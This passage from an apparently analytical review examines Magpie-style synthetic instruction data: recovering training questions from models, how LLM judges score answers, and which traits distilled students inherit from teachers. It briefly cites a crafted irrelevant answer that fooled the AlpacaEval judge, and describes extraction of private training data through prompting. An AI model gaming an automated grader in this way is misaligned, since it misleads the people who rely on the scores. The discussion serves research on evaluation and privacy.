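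To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from pretraining, the researchers compared the probability of each training question under the base model and the trained one. Many questions became more likely, some rising from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If these are the chances of drawing the whole question in one attempt, such a question would go from appearing once in 100 billion samples, on average, to once in 100,000.

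The millionfold increase could have a cause other than memorisation. The template introduces a problem, and reinforcement learning repeatedly pairs it with mathematics questions, so the trained model might give a higher probability to any question of that kind. The comparison covered only questions from the training set. Including similar questions from outside it would have shown how much of the increase was specific to the training data.

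The extracted questions also worked for training. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the Qwen2.5 7B base model with 57,000 public questions, then drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. They used Gemini 2.5 to remove invalid, incomplete and incorrect samples and picked 57,000 of the rest at random. A second copy of the base model, trained on this set, performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

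### Why masking does not prevent it

The model uses the same parameters to process requests and answers, so an update that makes an answer more likely can also change the probability of a masked request. Barbero and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. For a request $Q$ and an answer $A$, one step of SFT with masking changes the parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q; \theta)$$

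where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the step is small, the effect on the request is approximately

$$\log P(Q; \theta') - \log P(Q; \theta) \approx \eta \, \big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q; \theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log P(Q; \theta)$$

If the gradients for the answer and the request point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive and the request becomes more likely, even though the loss excluded it. This seems plausible for many examples, since answers often repeat the question's names, numbers and phrases. The worked solution about Emily, for example, restates her height and how much she grew. Barbero and colleagues describe the argument as speculation and did not measure the gradients.

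A more direct test comes from Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned chat models on 5,040 mathematics or coding examples, sometimes with the loss on every token and sometimes on the answers alone. They then asked each model for questions on about 400 topics, drawing an average of 100 per topic, and counted how many of the training questions had a close match in meaning. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

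| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Loss on answers only | Loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, OpenMathInstruct | 0.24% | 1.21% | 4.15% |
| Qwen, OpenMathInstruct | 1.28% | 1.80% | 2.73% |
| Llama, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.88% | 3.79% |
| Qwen, AceReason | 0.55% | 1.03% | 2.33% |

Masking the questions, so that the loss covered only the answers, reduced the effect in all four cases, but between a quarter and a half of the increase remained. The gradient argument predicts this, although the numbers are small (1.21% is about 60 questions). Fine-tuning on answers may also teach a model what the questions in a dataset are generally like, which would produce some matches even if the model remembered no particular question.

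A model can also learn user requests during earlier training. Developers who include instruction data in pretraining or midtraining normally apply the loss to every token, so the model has already trained on those requests before SFT masks them. The coverage results are consistent with this, since examples with related examples in the earlier data appeared in the output more often. For most models, outsiders can't tell how much each route contributes.

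Chat models may also learn how users generally behave and generate requests from that. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested a related ability in 11 open-weight models. Each model answered a benchmark question and then continued under the user's header, and another model judged whether the continuation was a real reaction to the answer. When the models always generated the most probable token, most of them almost never produced a real reaction, and they often repeated the original question instead. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3.5-27B reacted sensibly to 22% of its answers on GSM8K, up from none.

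These results suggest that models are poor at imagining a user's response, which counts somewhat against the idea. But users have little to say after a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. The judge also counted a new, unrelated task as a failure, though Magpie is meant to generate such tasks at the start of a conversation.

### Memorised or merely predictable

The most serious objection to the embedding results is that a model can produce something close to a training example without having memorised it. OLMo 2's SFT data contains many school arithmetic problems, so a newly written problem about sharing a pizza will probably closely resemble one of them.

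Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that any claim of memorisation needs a matched comparison with text the model never saw. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it correctly produced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and about 24% as often for comparable passages written after the data was collected. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text.

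That test required an exact match, and far more outputs can pass an embedding threshold by chance. Cooper and colleagues note that it is hard to design a measure of similarity in meaning that detects memorisation but not generalisation. A suitable control for the OLMo 2 experiment would be to train a version of the model on half of the SFT data and search its output for both halves. If 10% of the examples it trained on had a match above 0.95, compared with 4% of those it had never seen, about two fifths of the apparent memorisation would be due to the examples being predictable.

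This problem especially affects short, general requests. Furukawa and Oprea also tried Finance Alpaca, a dataset whose instructions average 12 tokens. Before fine-tuning on it, their four models produced close matches in meaning for 0.50% to 2.16% of its instructions. The models may have seen similar data before, or such instructions may be easy to invent. Someone who finds "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" in both Magpie and a private dataset therefore learns very little from the match.

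*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compares models with earlier versions that had not yet trained on the code being tested. In one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% nearly word for word, while the earlier version completed 1.2%. Without this comparison, most of the matches would have looked like the result of the later training.

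They then compared how the original and generated functions behaved on the same inputs. For 0.3% to 3.4% of functions, depending on the model and dataset, the later model's version behaved like the original despite substantially different text, while the earlier model's version did not. Text matching missed over 90% of the functions that this test flagged. Barbero and colleagues therefore seem to be right that string matching overlooks real memorisation, although their own experiment can't show how much. Meeus and colleagues also found more of this memorisation where the training data contained many functions with similar meanings, a pattern much like the uneven coverage in OLMo 2.

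### New data or a partial copy

Some of OLMo 2's output samples are copies of training examples with small changes, while others share only a subject or a format with anything in the SFT data. The proportions depend on a threshold that people chose by eye.

The Llama 3 models behind Magpie's main datasets are harder to assess. *GR-SAP* (2026), which applies the same extraction to four model families to preserve their safety training, states that only OLMo 2, among the models it uses, comes with its training corpus. Llama 3 might repeat less than OLMo 2 if its alignment data contains fewer variations on standard exercises, or more if Meta trained on the data for longer.

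When a model's training data is private, its output still gives some indirect clues about that data. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, using openings as vague as "Actually," and no chat template. Programming and mathematics made up just over half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, while Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on many exam questions. These patterns may indicate what kinds of data a developer used, but they can't identify any copied examples.

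Barbero and colleagues conclude that if a teacher model repeats some of its training data, a student distilled from its output is partly training on that original data too. This holds for any copy that survives filtering, whether or not the student memorises it.

Even when a teacher model's output contains its training data, the student may memorise little of it. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large model on a million web passages, then trained a smaller one to match its token probabilities on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a small model with ordinary training had not, and the student memorised only 18 of these. Training a student on text written by the teacher, as Magpie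 does, passed on 2.7 times as many. That is still a small number, but the test would have missed a copy that changed a single word, such as the problem about Emily.

A team that publishes Magpie-style data can find and remove near copies of public datasets, but not near copies of the teacher's private data, so it may be releasing parts of another company's dataset without being able to tell which parts. Researchers therefore cannot assume that such a dataset is independent of the data it replaces.

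## How well models trained on this data perform

Magpie's output works well for training chat models, however much of it repeats Meta's private data. Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 examples, and it scored slightly higher on one popular benchmark than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version of the same model. It did much worse than Meta's version at school mathematics. The first result calls for caution because another model did the grading.

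### How the benchmarks score answers

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 requests like those that people typed into Alpaca's public demonstration. The model being tested and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every request. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so a model that does as well as the baseline scores 50%.

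The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fit a formula that predicts the judge's preferences:

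$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the function that also turns reward differences into probabilities. The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the middle term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length influences the judge. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request $x$, which may affect the two models differently.

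The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.8 for one request and a longer answer contributes 0.6. The model's predicted chance of winning is then 45% with the length term and 31% without it.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same three instructions. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

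Length still has some influence on length-controlled win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can write to a given length. Changing only the target length moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction also does not account for other biases, such as a preference for lists. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for giving the same irrelevant answer to every request. That answer was designed to attack the judge, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but it shows that a high score does not require useful answers.

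Arena-Hard uses more demanding requests. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each request on seven qualities, including how specific it was and whether it required expert knowledge, and the researchers sampled 500 requests from the highest-scoring topics. For each request, the judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers.

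MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn conversations, and the judge scores every answer from 1 to 10. It is the weakest of the three benchmarks at distinguishing between models. When Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models, MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the possible pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

### The experiment on Llama 3 8B

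Xu and colleagues trained the same base model on Magpie data and on a range of public datasets. All the scores are percentages:

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as teacher | 100,000 | 7.21 | 5.18 | 4.0 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.29 | 5.44 | 3.6 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.73 | 7.20 | 6.5 |
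| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.62 | 10.58 | 8.7 |
| UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 272,000 | 18.36 | 17.33 | 14.8 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.66 | 23.99 | 14.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, then DPO on Magpie pairs | 400,000 | 50.10 | 53.53 | 35.7 |
| Meta's own data (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | Over 10 million | 22.92 | 22.57 | 20.6 |

After SFT alone, the Magpie-Pro model led Meta's by about two points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. However, changing the target length can produce a six-point difference, and Meta's model was ahead on Arena-Hard. The two models are more fairly described as level at chat.

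Magpie's lead over the other public datasets is too large to dismiss in this way. But WildChat differs from Magpie in both its requests, which come from people, and its answers, which come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the gap between them doesn't show that Magpie's requests are better than real ones.

The comparison with Self-Instruct is more direct because Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated both datasets. With 100,000 training examples each, the model trained on Magpie scored 20.17 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 15.7 on Arena-Hard, while the model trained on Self-Instruct scored 7.21 and 4.0. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seed instructions, which kept most of the new instructions to the same few patterns. The answers may also have contributed. In the official Self-Instruct procedure, which Xu and colleagues followed, the generating model answers after reading worked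 examples of other tasks, and it may imitate their brevity. Magpie uses the chat template, so the generating model answers as it would answer a user.

Larger datasets helped only a little. Increasing unfiltered Magpie-Air data from 300,000 examples to three million raised the length-controlled score from 21.99 to 22.96. Filtering Magpie-Pro helped more, raising the score from 21.65 to 25.08 without changing the number of examples.

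The standard filter keeps the longest answers, which could have inflated these results. Another filter ignored answer length and selected requests for quality and difficulty. The model trained on its data scored almost the same as the standard filter's model with the length correction (24.85), but lower without it (25.12, compared with 29.47). Choosing long answers therefore seems to have mainly raised the uncorrected score.

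The DPO result is the most impressive, but it also calls for the most caution. A score of 50.10 means the judge rated an 8-billion-parameter model as highly as GPT-4 Turbo. Yet on Arena-Hard's more difficult requests, the same model won only 35.7% of comparisons with an older GPT-4. A reward model selected the preference pairs, so the training may have favoured features that automatic graders score highly.

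The advantage over official models was less consistent outside the Llama family. Trained on Magpie-Pro data, Qwen1.5-4B scored 9.10 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 5.89 for the developer's own chat version. Qwen1.5-7B scored slightly higher than its official version, at 15.10 to 14.75, and Qwen2-1.5B scored slightly lower than its official version.

### Mathematics, knowledge and safety

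Models trained on Magpie data lose their advantage on tests with fixed answers, which need no judge, such as GSM8K for school mathematics and MMLU for academic knowledge. OpenHermes 2.5, included for comparison, contains a million conversations from a mixture of public datasets.

| Training data for Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 8.29 | 65.23 | 50.57 |
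| OpenHermes 2.5 | 12.89 | 65.70 | 67.02 |
| WildChat | 14.62 | 65.95 | 48.75 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 25.08 | 64.25 | 47.92 |
| Magpie-Pro with added reasoning data | Not given | 65.65 | 63.08 |
| Meta's own data | 22.92 | 67.82 | 71.72 |

The Magpie-Pro model scored almost 24 points below Meta's on GSM8K, and adding reasoning data closed a little under two thirds of that gap. OpenHermes 2.5 scored even higher on GSM8K, but its AlpacaEval score was about half of Magpie-Pro's.

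Without the extra data, the Magpie-Pro model averaged 61.58 across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models trained on six of the eight public datasets in the comparison averaged higher, a difference that AlpacaEval scores alone would not have shown.

The model was also easier to misuse than Meta's. It refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 93% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 80% of openly harmful requests, compared with 85%. But it did better on some privacy tests. In one, it refused 71% of requests for private information, while Meta's model refused 33%.

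### Whether 300,000 examples can replace ten million

Xu and colleagues compare their 300,000 examples with the more than ten million that Meta used, and take the similar chat scores as evidence of Magpie's quality. But Magpie's teacher models had already been trained on Meta's data, so that data also contributed indirectly to the Magpie model.

The experiment shows that a few hundred thousand outputs from an existing aligned model can give a base model much of the same ability to chat, which is useful to anyone who wants to align a new base model cheaply. It doesn't show that Meta could have aligned its own model with 300,000 examples, since Meta had no finished Llama-3-Instruct to learn from. Meta's data also had to teach mathematics and refusals, where the Magpie model is weaker.

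The GPT-4 judge may also bias the results. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judge models favour student models trained on data from the judge itself, a model derived from it, a model it was derived from, or another model in the same family. In this experiment, that bias would probably work against Magpie, because OpenAI models wrote the answers in WildChat and ShareGPT, while Llama models wrote Magpie's. Judges also seem to agree on large differences. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus and then Mistral Large, the scores changed but the order of the five models they compared did not.

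A bias toward fluent, detailed answers that the judges share is harder to rule out, because changing the judge would not reveal it. The GSM8K and MMLU results are the better check, and they don't support a general claim that models trained on this data match Meta's.

### Human requests with model answers

If an aligned model can write both halves of the data, human requests might no longer be necessary. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this with about 454,000 opening requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public log of chatbot conversations. They discarded the original answers and had newer open-weight models write replacements. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of this data and Magpie data, and tested it on MT-Bench:

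| Teacher | Examples in each dataset | Requests by the teacher (Magpie) | Requests by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B for Magpie, 405B for the other | 300,000 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

In the first two rows, the same teacher answered both sets of requests. Models trained on the human requests scored 0.59 and 0.68 points higher, several times the variation between repeated runs. The advantage is much smaller in the third row, even though the larger teacher answered the human requests.

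The answers affected a model's score more than the source of the requests did. A model trained on the best of the original LMSYS answers scored 4.15, while one trained on Llama 3.1 405B's answers to the same pool of requests scored 6.82. Most of the original answers came from the weaker chatbots of 2023.

Ichinose and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, later found that 32.5% of MT-Bench's conversations include a request that appears word for word in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The student may therefore have trained on good answers to test questions. Ma and colleagues also chose the highest-rated examples from their much larger dataset. In the first comparison they kept only about one in nine, which could have helped their results.

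Ichinose and colleagues removed the overlapping requests and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 80,000 examples from each dataset. The model trained on human requests with Gemma 2 answers scored 37.52 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 25.21 for the one trained on Magpie-Pro. However, Llama 3 70B generated Magpie-Pro, so the teachers also differed. Human requests probably help, but neither experiment cleanly measures how much.

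The advantage also depended on the student model. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B did better with human requests, but OLMo 2 13B scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with Magpie. With human requests, OLMo scored higher on the first turn (7.50 versus 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 versus 6.50). That Magpie dataset contains two-turn conversations, while Ma and colleagues used only single exchanges. This difference could explain OLMo's result, but not why the other students did better on second turns.

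For Japanese, they machine-translated the requests and used the same two teacher models to generate answers in Japanese. Four of the five student models then scored higher than their developers' own aligned versions on a Japanese MT-Bench. But training on the Japanese examples barely improved a Llama model's scores on academic tests in Japanese. The model could write, role-play and answer science questions in Japanese, but it did poorly on Japanese history and social manners. Further pretraining on Japanese text did improve its performance in these subjects. The instruction data seems to have taught the model to use knowledge it already had, without adding much knowledge about Japan.

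### Whether students learn style or ability

This distinction between using and acquiring knowledge goes back to an influential criticism of Alpaca and similar models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

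The workers had missed many factual errors. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before training on ChatGPT data and 15 afterwards. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT data did not.

The student models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. For comparison, two separate answers from ChatGPT matched 83% of the time. In one example, the student answered a technical question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

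Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training LLaMA 13B on them raised its score from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. They concluded that matching ChatGPT in general would take an enormous and much more varied dataset, and that developers should concentrate on building better base models.

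Later results mostly support them on factual knowledge. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score stayed between about 63 and 66 whichever public dataset Xu and colleagues trained it on, even as its AlpacaEval score more than tripled. The quality of the base model also matters. When Ichinose and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on Magpie-Pro, it scored 42.91 on WildBench, about 16 points more than Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data.

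The argument works less well for mathematics. Magpie-Air's teacher, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, started from the same base model as the student, so both had learned the same things in pretraining. Yet the student scored 52.24 on GSM8K, compared with the teacher's 71.72. The gap must come from later training, and the 15-point gain from adding reasoning data to Magpie-Pro suggests that synthetic examples can supply part of what is missing. The added data provided targeted practice, as in the Natural Questions experiment, but in a broad skill instead of one kind of trivia.

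Developers now also use far more imitation data. OpenThoughts 3, for example, has more than 60 times as many tokens as the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues tried. Their description of imitation as a "false promise" was reasonable for small, general datasets and the weak base models of 2023, but it is too pessimistic about skills that a student model can learn from worked examples.

### Which teachers suit which students

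The strongest available model is not always the best teacher. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 Magpie requests and trained five small base models on each set of answers. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every base model, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

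For one 4-billion-parameter student, they used a mixture of human and synthetic requests to compare open-weight teachers with GPT-4. The score is the average of length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.62 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 |

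GPT-4 came last among the teachers, even though GPT models were the judges. Xu and colleagues suspect that its short answers put it at a disadvantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's student also scored lowest when answer length was controlled for. The Qwen2.5 results show that a larger teacher is sometimes better.

The choice of teacher model affected scores more than the choice among one teacher's answers. With Gemma 2 9B as the teacher and the same student model, training on the best of five answers to each request gave an average score of 13.92, compared with 12.01 for the worst.

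They attribute this to compatibility, meaning that a small model may learn little from an answer too different from anything it would write. They estimate compatibility from the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before training, where a high loss means that the base model assigns the text low probability. Combining this loss with a reward model's score predicted the best teacher better than almost all the existing measures they tried. The method also saves compute because it avoids training a student on every candidate teacher's data.

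Their finding that students learn more from teachers in their own family fits this explanation. Gemma 2 2B learned best from its own aligned version, although this is of little practical use because anyone with access to that version could use it directly. The family advantage may also have helped Magpie. When Xu and colleagues kept Magpie-Air's requests but had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer them, the Llama student's length-controlled score fell by a third, from 22.66 to 15.01, barely above WildChat's. This suggests that the choice of answering model matters more than they claim, since they call the drop a slight degradation and say that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the answers. However, they also considered the Qwen model slightly weaker, which may explain part of the drop.

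Newer models show a similar but less regular pattern. In the experiments by Ichinose and colleagues, two of three students scored higher on WildBench when trained on ordinary answers from Qwen3 8B than on those from Qwen3 30B. However, a Qwen student did about as well with Gemma 3 27B as with Qwen3 8B. Which teacher is better can also depend on the language. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B was the better teacher for Llama 3.1 8B in English, but Gemma 2 27B was better for all five students in Japanese.

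Given these results, a small trial with several teachers makes more sense than choosing the largest one. For its own chat models, MagpieLM, the Magpie team switched from Llama to Gemma 2 9B to answer the Magpie requests.

### Magpie as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use Magpie for comparison, and newer datasets now beat it. Ichinose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on several public datasets and on their own:

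| Dataset | Examples | Requests | Answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 778,380 | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 15.07 |
| WebR-Basic | 87,490 | Llama 3 70B, from web pages | Llama 3 70B, from web pages | 20.30 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 299,912 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 24.77 |
| LMSYS requests, new answers | 453,737 | People | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.81 |
| LMSYS requests, new answers | 453,861 | People | Gemma 2 27B | 40.74 |
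| CoDIT | 250,333 | People | Gemma 3 27B, with contrastive decoding | 52.73 |

Magpie-Pro still scores well above WildChat, and it beats WebR-Basic, which the same teacher generated by rewriting web text. The datasets that score higher than Magpie-Pro all use both human requests and different teachers. The teacher clearly has a large effect, since changing only the teacher that wrote the answers, from Llama 3.1 405B to Gemma 2 27B, raised the score by almost 13 points.

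The lead of the Llama 3.1 answers over Magpie-Pro also depends on the length correction. Without it, Magpie-Pro leads 31.64 to 27.84. On WildBench, the human requests with Llama 3.1 answers lead by about four points.

Magpie's preference data has performed better. In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a method for generating preference data about the humanities and social sciences. They used DPO to train Qwen3 8B, which its developer had already aligned, separately on their own data and on several existing datasets. Before this training, the model averaged 60.70 across 17 benchmarks. Three versions of Magpie raised the average to between 61.73 and 62.00, compared with 61.37 for UltraFeedback and 63.05 for BridgeAlign.

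BridgeAlign leads the best Magpie version by only about a point, and many of the benchmarks test writing, role-playing and social understanding, which suit BridgeAlign's subject matter. All the gains are small, probably because an aligned model has less to learn from this kind of data than a base model does. On AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean no change, the judge preferred the Magpie-trained models to the original Qwen3 8B between 50.85% and 52.78% of the time.

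The Magpie datasets in both studies came from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released in 2024, so their lower scores are stronger evidence that the datasets are outdated than that the method is. To test the method itself, researchers would need a current teacher model to write a set of requests, then answer those requests and an equal number from real users.

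## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Besides the skills that benchmarks measure, a student model may learn its teacher's mistakes, tone, narrow range of answers and way of handling harmful requests. Some traits pass to the student even when a reader would find no trace of them in the training text.

### Why the student comes to resemble the teacher

SFT makes the text in a dataset more probable. If a teacher model wrote that text, training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, as Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, derives in a few lines. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $z$ to a request, and $p(z)$ the student's probability for the same answer. Averaged over many answers drawn from the teacher, the SFT loss is the cross-entropy:

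$$H(q, p) = -\sum_z q(z) \log p(z)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_z q(z) \log q(z)$ splits this into two parts:

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_z q(z) \log q(z) + \sum_z q(z) \big(\log q(z) - \log p(z)\big)$$

The first part, the teacher's entropy, measures how varied the teacher's answers are. Training the student does not change it, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the second part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$. The divergence is zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher, and positive otherwise.

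Suppose the teacher gets a date wrong in 20% of its answers to a history question. A student that also gets it wrong 20% of the time has zero divergence from the teacher. A student that gets it wrong only 1% of the time is more accurate, but its divergence is 0.43, so training would push it towards the teacher's error rate.

The sampling method also matters. Magpie generates answers by always taking the teacher's most probable token. A wrong token with a probability of 60% therefore appears every time, while one with a probability of 20% never appears if the right token has the other 80%. This removes some errors, makes others universal, and reduces variety.

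### When the student writes the text

During SFT, the student only continues text written by the teacher. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one mistake can lead to text unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Lambert compares this with a result from imitation learning. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of the teacher's path, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. If the teacher instead corrects the learner's own attempts, the bound falls to $\epsilon L$.

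On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. The training signal for a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and each $\pi$ is a model's probability for it, given the request and the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely.

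On-policy distillation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, the reverse of the divergence that SFT minimises. SFT penalises a student for leaving out anything the teacher might write, whereas on-policy distillation penalises it for writing things the teacher would not. The student can therefore produce only a few of the teacher's common answers.

The method has become common in 2026. Lambert's examples include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash, two Chinese models whose developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one student. The teacher and student normally need the same token vocabulary, which favours teachers from the developer's own model family.

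On-policy distillation also leaves a developer with no fixed dataset of teacher answers to publish, because the student's text changes after every update and the teacher contributes only probabilities. The developer could release the requests, but anyone repeating the training would also need the teacher.

### Errors and tone

Some inherited errors are easy to see and remove. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher's explanations sometimes relied on having the correct diagnosis in advance. The student copied this pattern in tests, where it had no access to the diagnosis. Filtering removed nearly all such explanations from the training data, and a student trained on the filtered data did not reproduce the pattern. That student was also significantly more accurate than the teacher at diagnosing cases, while the student trained on unfiltered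 data was not.

Other errors survive filtering. Gemini, Google's family of models, sometimes produces answers that question whether the year is 2026. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* described an attempt to trace this habit. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 requests from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the model that wrote the answers. The doubt persisted in the version trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in the one trained on the dataset's original answers.

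They then selected the 734 requests for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Deleting these examples had almost no effect on the student, because it still generalised from Gemini's remaining answers. Keeping the requests but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the habit, because this gave the student examples of what to do instead.

A teacher's emotional tone can persist in the same way. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) had Gemma answer 20,000 of Olmo 3's requests, removed every exchange with any sign of negative emotion, and trained a Qwen base model on the rest. The student's distress still averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10, higher than that of a student with a Llama teacher. Removing about twice as many examples lowered the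 average only to 0.63.

These scores are low, and most of the distress was mild. Google DeepMind also found that negative emotion in its own student depended more on the requests than on which model answered them. The teacher's influence on tone therefore seems less consistent than its influence on the date error.

### Narrowed variety

A student can also become repetitive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which all began from the same base model. For each request, a model wrote 16 answers, and the researchers measured how far apart their meanings were. The figures are averages over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's variety:

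| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, with SFT on reasoning from two teachers | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, with SFT on data from several sources | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The researchers link the large drop in Think to its narrow set of teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This is plausible, but the comparison with Instruct does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and the two datasets differ in content. No version was trained on human answers, so some of the drop could come from SFT of any kind. RL-Zero, which used no teacher's text, is the best evidence that the drop isn't inevitable.

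The outputs became less varied in meaning but not in wording. In creative writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A filter that counts shared words, like the one in Self-Instruct, would miss ideas repeated in different words.

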